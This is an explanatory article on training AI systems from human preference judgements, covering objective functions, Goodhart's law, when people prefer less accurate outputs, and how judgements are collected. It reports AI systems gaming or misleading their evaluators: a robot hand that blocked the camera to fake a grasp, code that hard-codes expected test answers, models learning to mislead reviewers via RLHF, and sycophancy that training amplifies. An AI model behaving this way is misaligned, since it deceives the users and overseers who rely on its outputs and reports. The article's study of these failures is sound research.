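# Training AI systems on human preference: how judgements become objective functions, and when preferred outputs are less accurate

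## Why systems are trained on human judgement

In training on human preference, people compare or rate an AI system's outputs, and engineers use those judgements to steer what the system produces. Companies use this method for chat models that answer questions and write code. Researchers have also applied it to image generators and to detectors that draw boxes around objects in pictures. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that score well with a second model, which is trained to imitate people's judgements. The method exists because many of the things people want from software, such as a readable summary or a natural-looking photograph, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. A weakness of the method is that people sometimes approve of an output that is wrong.

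### Learning from a formula

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It turns an input into an output, a formula called the objective function turns that output into a single number, and the training program nudges the parameters in whichever direction improves the number. Then the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Engineers call the objective function a loss if the program lowers it and a reward if the program raises it. In the classic arrangement every training input comes with a ground truth, an independently established right answer, and the loss measures how far the output lies from it. For a network G that enlarges small photographs, training means finding the parameters θ that minimise

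(1/N) Σ loss(G_θ(small image), true large image)

over N training pairs. Nothing else about the task enters, so the network has no pressure to learn anything that the formula leaves out.

The usual loss for images is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in two images. Wang and Bovik (2009) explain in *Mean Squared Error* that it takes little computation, has no settings to choose, suits the mathematics of optimisation and is what everyone else uses. They also show that it is a poor measure of what people see. They took a photograph of Einstein and damaged it in several ways. A slight shift in brightness gave an error of 309, JPEG compression also gave 309 and blurring gave 308, though the pictures differ dramatically in visible quality. Shifting the whole picture slightly to one side raised the error to about 870, though hardly any viewer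 would mind.

Training a network to minimise pixel error tends to produce blurry images. Suppose a network is enlarging a small photograph that doesn't show whether a thin bright line falls on one pixel or its neighbour, where bright is 1 and dark is 0. If the network commits to one position, it is exactly right half the time and wrong on both pixels otherwise, for an expected total squared error of 1. If it gives both pixels a value of 0.5, it is never exactly right, but its total squared error is always 0.5. Training therefore favours the blurred version. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) describes the result over a whole image as a pixel-by-pixel average of the plausible sharp images, which is typically too smooth to look real.

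Training a system to raise an automatic score can also make its writing worse. ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one a person wrote. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser directly on ROUGE by reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. Single-word overlap rose from 38.30 to 41.16, but when people rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, readability had dropped from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary scored 50, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary model's version, even though it ended in stray fragments, the last of them the single word "And". Mixing ROUGE with the older objective of predicting the next word of the human-written summary raised readability to 7.04 and kept part of the gain in overlap.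 The better formula helped, but people had to read the summaries to find out that it was needed.

### Asking people instead

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Image Quality Assessment* that the only "correct" way to measure the quality of pictures meant for people is to ask viewers, but that this is usually too slow and expensive. Researchers had therefore spent some three decades developing formulas to predict viewers' judgements. Mannos and Sakrison pioneered weighting each error by how visible it is. Wang and colleagues instead proposed comparing local brightness, contrast and structure, and tested their index against people's ratings of 344 compressed images. Ledig and colleagues later trained a network to enlarge photographs and fool a second network, which was learning to tell enlarged photographs from real ones. Viewers rated the results closer to the originals than those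 of any earlier method. In all of this work, though, researchers used human ratings to check an objective they had designed by other means.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted the objective to the judgements themselves. The idea had precursors, on much simpler tasks. Their starting point was that nobody knows how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensors, and that no person can sit and score the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that such a system needs. Their solution ran three processes side by side:

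1. The system practises, and the program records what it does.
2. A person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices (by way of the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical recipe for turning paired choices into scores), and its predictions become the reward for further practice.

The team asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and on one of them, Qbert, the system never got past the first level with real human feedback. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*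 (2017), a post announcing the work, compares this with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to summarise Reddit posts. They objected that the standard alternative, training a model to imitate human-written text, does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym. Judges preferred their smaller preference-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate.

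The step to chat models came in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers to the kinds of requests people actually send to a language model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors preferred the output of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The preference-trained models were also more accurate. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the input contains, they made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Preferred outputs are often more accurate, which is a large part of why the method spread. Developers have since used variants of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have matched a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves,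 and not to human values at large.

### Three quantities that can come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an output, and the distinction applies to images as well as text. The true objective, R*, is what the developers want from an output, such as a correct answer. Human approval, R-human, stands in for the true objective. It is people's judgement of the output, usually made alone and short of time. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic stand-in for human approval that the system trains on, most often a reward model.

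Comparing three programs written for the same small task shows how the developers' goal, a reviewer's judgement and an automatic reward can differ. Suppose the developers want a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A reviewer thinks of two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 10, 20, 30 should give 20. The reviewer runs both and skims the code. Since nobody can pay a reviewer to look at every attempt during training, the automatic reward gives a point to any program that passes the two tests.

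| What the program does | R-train (passes both tests) | R-human (reviewer approves) | R* (right on every list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates, sorts, returns the second from the top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stores the two expected answers and returns 0 for any other list | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts and returns the second from the top, duplicates included | Yes | Yes | No |

The last program returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, but the right answer is 3. Training on the automatic reward does not favour the correct program over either of the others. The example only slightly simplifies a real experiment. Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests for each problem as their reward when they measured whether RLHF makes code more convincing without making it more correct.

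The program with the stored answers gets a high score from the reward model, or from whatever automatic measure is used instead, but people see the fault at once. The garbled summaries with high ROUGE scores are another example of this failure. Stiennon and colleagues also produced it when they deliberately trained a range of models harder and harder against one reward model. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This failure wastes effort, but the damage is limited as long as someone checks the outputs, because they can recognise the bad ones and discard them.

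Human reviewers also wrongly accept the program that mishandles duplicates. Wen and colleagues point out that misleading reviewers is harder for a system to learn by accident, because training never exposes it to them directly, and a flaw that exploits the automatic reward must also work on them. But a reward model learns from the judgements of similar people, so it tends to miss the same errors. When this failure happens, the training reward and human approval rise together, so the usual warning sign of a gap between them does not appear.

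In early work on training from human judgement, OpenAI described a robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only video from a camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding something it had not touched. Clips that looked like a grasp won the comparisons, so this behaviour could arise without any intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

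The summarisation model trained by Ziegler and colleagues is a less clear example. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the team. The model had become a "smart copier" that skipped greetings and other preamble and copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Copying served the true objective in one respect, because it kept most summaries accurate. The source supported everything in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that imitated human summaries and paraphrased badly. The instructions told judges to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Yet judges liked the first three sentences of an article even better than the model's summaries, and far better than human-written ones, which suggests that some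 of them were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They were rewarding part of what the researchers meant by a good summary. The team also warned that when the same pool of judges trains and scores a model, a high score proves only that the model has fitted those judges.

### Goodhart's law

Both failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later restated it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

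Goodhart's law is too strong as a slogan, since many systems improve when engineers optimise an imperfect measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far does not help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often the measure has extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose measured score exceeds a threshold m, then raising m.

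If true quality and the error in measuring it both follow bell curves, and quality varies more than the error, selecting outputs with higher scores still raises average quality. For example, if quality has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, outputs that score above a high threshold m have an average true quality of about 0.8m. As the threshold rises, the score becomes less useful for ranking the outputs that pass it, but their average quality keeps rising. Average quality instead falls towards its minimum when very large errors are much more common than very high quality and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs, because a very high score then mostly reflects a very large error.

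Preference training could be either case. A system can safely be optimised a good deal for a judge's approval if the judge's mistakes are modest and scattered. A judge with one large blind spot, like the missing depth in the robot video, is closer to the second case, because the outputs that exploit the blind spot are the ones that fail to do the task. The mathematics alone is not enough to tell which description fits a given set of judges, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common extreme errors are in real applications.

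## Deciding whether preference is the right target

The damage done by judges' blind spots depends on why the developers wanted people's approval. A team should decide why it wants approval before it collects any judgements, because "I like this one" can mean different things.

### Three situations

Sometimes an output's only purpose is to be liked. A decorative picture for a birthday card succeeds if the people who see it like it, and no hidden fact could prove them wrong. In *How Can We Support Users' Preferential Choice?*, Jameson, Gabrielli and colleagues (2011) call choices with no correct or incorrect option "preferential". For these choices, human approval is the true objective, and the remaining worry is that the training reward might diverge from it.

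In other projects, a judge's preference is evidence of something the judge cannot fully check. A person comparing two answers to a tax question is trying to pick the correct one, but may not know the tax code. Their approval therefore measures correctness with some error, and the team needs to know how large that error is.

People may also like answers that are against their own interests. Someone who asks a chat model about a business plan may enjoy praise more than a warning that would save them money, so training on approval can produce sycophancy. Better-informed judges do not necessarily solve this problem, because the person may already know which reply is more pleasant, and the harm comes later.

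One product can fall into all three situations. The same chat model might write a limerick, calculate a mortgage payment and comment on somebody's plan to quit a job, so developers have to decide for each kind of request whether preference is the right target.

### The case for preference as the standard

Developers make these outputs for people, so it seems natural for people to be the final judges of them. Wang and colleagues took this view of pictures, saying that the only correct way to measure quality is to ask viewers. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a broader version in economics, where some theories treat satisfying a person's preferences as a suitable proxy for that person's welfare, on the grounds that people become better off as they get more of what they prefer.

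The alternatives to preference also depend on people's judgements about what to measure. ROUGE counts shared words and mean squared error averages squared pixel differences, and both choices favoured outputs that people disliked. Counting errors requires a decision about what an error is. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, analysed the raw data of 73 studies of people using software and found two meanings of "error". Some researchers counted slips along the way, such as missing a button, and others counted faults in the finished work. People who made fewer slips also tended to work faster, with a correlation of 0.441 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but for faults in the finished work the correlation was only 0.155. Two teams could therefore test the same product, count different errors and disagree about whether it had improved.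 Whoever writes a formula must also decide how to weigh accuracy against brevity, while asking people at least leaves that decision to those who will use the result.

The best-known defender of preference in AI is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what they are and learn about them from people's behaviour. By preferences he means everything a person cares about, including what happens much later. On this view, a person's choice between two answers is only evidence of what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the whole approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but acknowledge that its proponents have raised many of the difficulties themselves: people's preferences differ, change over time, are sometimes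 antisocial, and are hard to infer from behaviour.

### The case for treating preference as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word "preferentist" for a family of four claims:

- People act, roughly, to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.
- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
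- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They dispute all four. The objection that matters most for training is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences vary with the situation.

A rater who compares two chat replies, for example, follows instructions to judge something like how well each reply carries out the request, and so does not report what would make their own life go better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. A reward model fitted to such judgements can be a reasonable guide in the same context but is unlikely to be one outside it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the judgements stay fixed after collection, while users and the world keep changing.

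There is a mathematical difficulty as well. Reward learning commonly assumes that people choose the better option with some noise, so that

P(choosing c) ∝ exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the value that the person expects from option c, and β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 the choice is random. At β = 1, an option worth 1 beats an option worth 0 about 73% of the time, and as β grows the better option almost always wins. But if β and U both change sign, their product stays the same. A person who tends to pick what they value therefore produces exactly the same data as a person with the opposite values who tends to pick what they dislike. Nobody takes the second person seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule such cases out.

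If raters keep choosing the more confident answer, they may value confidence itself, or they may value correctness and take confidence as a sign of it. A team can't tell which from the choices alone and needs other evidence, such as a set of questions with known answers.

Preferences can also be poor guides to a person's interests. Li reports two standard objections to the welfare theories, that people may be misinformed and that they may have adapted their wants to constrained circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the further worry that an AI system can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting them or by shaping what people come to want, and a satisfaction score does not distinguish between the two. One response is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if they knew more or thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as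 a partial solution. It works when people's preferences change because they have learned something, but not when an addictive environment has changed them, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

They propose aligning each system with a standard suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate that standard. Developers would then ask raters something closer to "would a good assistant have written this?" than "which do you like?" But someone still has to judge the answer, and that person can miss the same errors.

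For many projects the two camps hardly disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward can be appropriate where the task is limited and people know how to weigh its parts, as in buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. Enlarging images probably qualifies too. However, limiting the task makes its parts easier to weigh without making the output easier to check. A student doing maths homework, for example, may know how much length to put up with for a correct solution and still be unable to tell whether the solution is correct.

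### How often people prefer what works

Human-factors researchers, who study how people use equipment, were comparing preference with performance long before chat models existed. *Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) distinguished how much users like a system from how well they can use it. It examined 57 published studies, and in about three quarters of the cases users preferred the design with which they performed best. Few of the papers gave full statistics, so Nielsen and Levy could record only whether the two measures favoured the same design.

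Hornbæk and Law avoided this problem by requesting the data from 386 studies from 2003 to 2005. The 73 usable data sets showed a weaker relationship. Satisfaction correlated at 0.164 with effectiveness (mostly error rates) and at 0.196 with efficiency (mostly speed), so it accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation in either. The direction was more dependable, with a positive correlation in 86% of the studies for effectiveness and 81% for efficiency. In the studies that recorded which interface people preferred, error rates were about 13% with the preferred one and 18% with the others, and people worked about 20% faster with it. A team with no other evidence should choose the design that people prefer.

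When researchers ask about satisfaction also matters. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) reports that satisfaction ratings of a whole test correlated with performance at 0.16 to 0.24, less strongly than ratings of each task did. Most of Hornbæk and Law's studies asked about satisfaction only once or twice per participant, so their averages may understate how closely task-by-task ratings track performance.

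People were less reliable when they had to say how well they had done. In the six studies that compared participants' accuracy with their own assessment of it, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, and the average of 0.22 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Raters often only read or look at AI outputs, so there is little reason to expect them to notice more than these participants, who had just used the software themselves.

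### When people prefer the worse display

Andre and Wickens titled a 1995 article "When users want what's NOT best for them". In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) offer an explanation for one large group of such cases, based on their research for the US Navy. Users of tactical displays liked realistic 3-D miniatures of ships and aircraft and expected them to help, but in tests of naming, memorising and searching, people identified objects better with abstract military symbols. Many aircraft look alike, so their realistic icons do too, while the symbols are designed to be distinct. A 3-D view also makes it hard to tell an aircraft's heading from its pitch. In one illustration, two icons point the same way on the screen, although one aircraft is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending towards the east.

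Smallman and St. John also tested tools to help people catch up after an interruption. Many participants, and many of the researchers' colleagues, predicted that a high-speed replay of the missed events would be useful. The replay was worse than no tool, because users missed new changes while they watched the old ones. A plain table listing the changes did far better. In an earlier study, the table improved response times by up to 80% and eliminated misses, though users underestimated how much it would help.

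Their explanation is that seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people trust a display that resembles the world. They don't notice the resulting errors because nothing corrects them. People judge distance well within arm's reach because their movements give them constant feedback. Beyond that, they increasingly underestimate distance and rarely find out. Feedback could also explain why preference does fairly well in ordinary usability tests, where users notice a clumsy menu as they work. An officer who misidentifies an aircraft on a screen may not notice the mistake.

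Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, compared which weather maps people preferred with how well they used them. Undergraduates answered questions using maps with varying amounts of irrelevant information. The extra variables made them slower and less accurate, yet they favoured complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists were also slower and less accurate with the complex maps, but they were just as likely as the students to prefer realistic maps and more likely to choose ones with unnecessary weather variables. A project that recruits specialists as judges therefore cannot assume that they know which output will serve them best.

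Stevens and Carlson note in *Is simpler always better?* that detail sometimes helps with spatial judgements and sometimes overloads people. Smallman and St. John's caricatured icons, which kept the familiar look but dropped the distracting detail, did very well on both preference and performance. A team that measures both may find that it does not have to choose between them.

People can misjudge what drives their choices, so asking for their criteria cannot replace observing what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 comparisons between situations in which an AI system might offer to draft something. The effort of writing the text predicted their choices well (a correlation of 0.597). Urgency did not predict them at all, although the same people ranked it as the most important factor.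 The situations were hypothetical, so the experiment could not test which offers would have helped.

### Questions for placing a project

Bailey (1993) advised designers to distinguish preference from performance and optimise one, because there is usually no time to optimise both. Five questions help with the choice.

1. **If everyone who saw the output liked it, could it still be wrong?** If not, being liked is the purpose, and preference is the right target. A decorative landscape qualifies, but a landscape that illustrates a geography textbook may not.
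2. **Who or what uses the output next?** People can judge a box that shows them where a car is. If the box goes to software that steers around the car, their liking is at most evidence.
3. **Would the judge notice a mistake in the time available?** If not, approval is evidence, and the team needs cases with known answers to find out how often its judges approve of wrong outputs.
4. **Could a more pleasing output leave the person worse off?** If so, liking and interest can conflict, and the team needs to find out what happened to people after they took the advice.
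5. **Does a minority pay for what the majority likes?** *Why we care more about effectiveness than efficiency or satisfaction* (2017), a post on a British government blog, describes online forms that do not jump automatically from one box to the next. Some people grumble about this in tests, then fill in the form anyway. The designers know of no automatic version that works for everybody, and they give priority to the few people whom it might stop from finishing.

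## Collecting the judgements

Once a team has decided what it wants people's approval to measure, it has to design the judges' task. Judges can give different verdicts on the same outputs if the format, the question or the time allowed changes, and a system trained on their verdicts learns those differences too.

### Choosing, rating or selecting

In a pairwise choice, a judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. In a rating task, the judge scores each output, for example from 1 to 5. In a multiple selection, the judge sees several outputs and marks every acceptable one.

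Ratings are quick and show how good an output is, but one judge's 3 may be another's 4. Choices between outputs avoid this problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge a total of 150 Chinese paintings in both ways. On a scale where 1 means every expert ranks the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be wider for subjective qualities such as "artistic conception". The experts made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for choices when the team compared equal numbers of each.

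Choices between outputs rank them but don't show whether any of them is good, so fifty bad paintings could produce the same choices as fifty good ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the choices to rank the paintings and used the ratings that the experts agreed on to set the scale.

Multiple selection, in which a judge marks every output that is good enough, provides some relative and some absolute information. A judge who marks two of five outputs implies six comparisons, since each marked output beats each of the other three, and also shows that those two are good enough. A judge who marks none rejects the whole batch, which a forced choice would hide. However, multiple selection doesn't show which of the two marked outputs is better.

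The format of the judgement can also change what people reward. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate chat answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. The disagreement is milder than that figure suggests, because it includes every case where one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and most conflicts involved answers of similar quality. In some cases, though, people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. One possible reason is that answers shown side by side can contradict each other, which alerts the judge that one is wrong.

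Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices between answers and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the choice-based system improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based one by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the choice-based system gained 4 points and the rating-based one 5. A team that collects judgements in the same format for training and testing may therefore overestimate its progress.

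### Wording the question

A question such as "Which answer is more helpful?" leaves each judge to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one judge may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Each judge can apply their own reading consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal that their readings differ. The team has to ask judges how they understood the question.

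Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a team can steer people towards one interpretation of "better". Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared short clips of play. The better clip could be the one where the vehicle earned more points or the one where it made better decisions. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from the goal might earn more points despite making worse decisions.

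Although all participants knew the same scoring rules, those who practised one reading with feedback made choices that fitted it more closely. Changing only the question also had an effect, but only for some readings and some versions of the game. Training participants on the harder reading in one game made no measurable difference when they then judged a different game. The researchers suspect that the training had tired participants out.

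### What lay judges miss

Ordinary members of the audience are the right judges of an output that only has to please them, but they can miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how often this happens with chat models.

Researchers collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

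Some pairs included a response to a different request. Workers scored that response lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also tended to mark it as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on what the user asked. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of an output affects judgements of its separate qualities.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in simple or complex language. They checked a sample of about 300 responses themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

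| Style | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, while the researchers found the most there. The researchers knew what they were looking for and checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. But the gap between the workers and the researchers is far too large for this to explain. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

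The instructions told workers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses, which left little time to look anything up. Wen and colleagues found that short deadlines become a bigger problem when the outputs come from a model already trained on such judgements.

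The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels and fact-checking where judges tend to prefer fluent wrong answers. Experts are expensive, and they can also choose badly, as the meteorologists who liked needlessly complicated maps did. One compromise is to have experts check a sample, as Hosking and colleagues did, to find out how much the cheaper judges miss. The textbook also suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch judges whose standards drift.

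Changing the order of the questions is a cheaper way to improve the judgements. When workers looked for errors before giving an overall score, almost every kind of error counted for more in that score, though this helps only with the errors they notice.

### Recording ties and disagreement

Two outputs may be equally good, or a judge may be unable to tell them apart. If the form doesn't let the judge say so, the judge has to pick one anyway, perhaps on a trivial difference. If it does, the team must decide what to do with those answers. Bansal and colleagues discarded "equal" votes before fitting their reward model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers. The data left for fitting a model then contain no examples of differences that people consider unimportant.

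The share of ties depends heavily on what judges are asked. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which people talk to two anonymous chat models at once and compare them. Ties made up 10% of votes on the overall winner and 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or conversations about sport and cooking may have given people nothing to judge safety by. A team that wants judgements about safety should show its judges conversations in which safety is at stake. Petrova and colleagues kept the ties and used a statistical model that includes the probability of a tie.

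Judges disagree with one another and with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

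Removing the least consistent judges changes the results. In the harm data, it reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because the more consistent half of the judges gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. A team that keeps every vote, labels each with a code for the judge, and repeats a few questions can at least compare the results with and without the filter.

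### What 50,000 votes reward

HUMAINE is large enough to show which qualities win votes. Participants choose their own topic and exchange at least three messages with two models, which receive identical text. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and name an overall winner. The task takes about 15 minutes. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports the results up to June 2026, from 51 models and 50,769 votes that named a winner. Prolific sells researchers access to paid participants like those whose judgements HUMAINE examines.

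Prolific tried to predict each vote from features of the conversation such as length, hedging, flattery and quality. The best predictors were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a language model to read both answers and name the winner added about one percentage point, and information about the voter did not help. Clear wins were easier to predict than close contests. The votes that the predictors got wrong may reflect qualities that nobody measured, or people who would vote differently on another day. Asking the same people to repeat their comparisons would help to separate these explanations, but Prolific has not yet done so. Another person's choice may not be a much better predictor. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which scored agreement differently, one person's choice matched the majority of three others about 63% of the time.

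A single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variance in people's answers to the five questions. In about 42% of votes, the overall winner also won on at least three of the four separate qualities and lost on none. In another 41% it won on fewer than three and tied on the rest, and in 17% it lost on at least one. Prolific calls the shared factor a halo effect, although models that really are better in several respects at once would also produce it. Either way, the five questions provide much less information than five separate measurements would. There is no general reason for a share of variance to match a rate of correct predictions, though Prolific thinks the similarity between the 65% here and the 66% rate of correct predictions is probably no coincidence.

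To find out what wins votes, Prolific used language models as judges to rate the content of each conversation. It reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.28 for substance means that if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, and one is better in substance by one standard deviation (roughly the usual gap between two answers), the better one has odds of 1.28 to 1, or a 56% chance of winning.

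| Advantage of one standard deviation in | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest (within models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures mix the effect of an answer's style with the general strength of the model that wrote it. If a model wins mainly because it is more useful, and it also flatters people, the pooled figures attribute some of its wins to flattery. The within-model figures adjust for each model's strength, a kind of statistical control that matters again when a team fits its objective. This adjustment removes about 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy. For model strength to inflate the pooled figure, the models that win for other reasons must also flatter more. Prolific instead attributes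 the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but those would lower the pooled figure.

These results count against the view that crowds mainly reward length and flattery. About 2.5 times as many answers won by being more effective, without being longer or more flattering, as won on length or flattery despite being less effective. Other evidence on length is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer responses until repetition set in. *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranked the qualities that people rewarded in three older datasets. Length came fifth for summaries, fourth for advice about academic life and second for answers based on documents. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were told to write for a high or a low score, they varied length more consistently than any other quality in all three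 datasets.

In the HUMAINE figures, "substance" is an AI judge's opinion of whether the answer achieved the user's goal. Nobody checked the facts against an independent source, so the figures do not show that voters recognise correct answers. Prolific does not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot rescore them. Answers whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91), a result similar to that of the assertiveness experiment.

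### How training enlarges a small bias

If a flattering answer has a 53% chance of winning instead of 50%, the difference hardly matters to someone choosing between two answers. It matters more in training, partly because extra votes do not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent mistakes tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, while a tendency that many judges share does not. The preference for flattery is indistinguishable from chance with ten votes but unmistakable with 10,000, and a reward model can learn it accurately. They suggest that tiring or distressing working conditions could shift many judges in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

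Training then multiplies the preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard result for an ideally trained model:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(k × reward),

where k measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the usual kind of reward model, if people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one at odds of 1.12 to 1, the gap between their rewards is the logarithm of 1.12. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.12 to the power k. Suppose that the model originally flatters in 10% of its answers. At k = 10 the share is 26%, and at k = 20 it is 52%.

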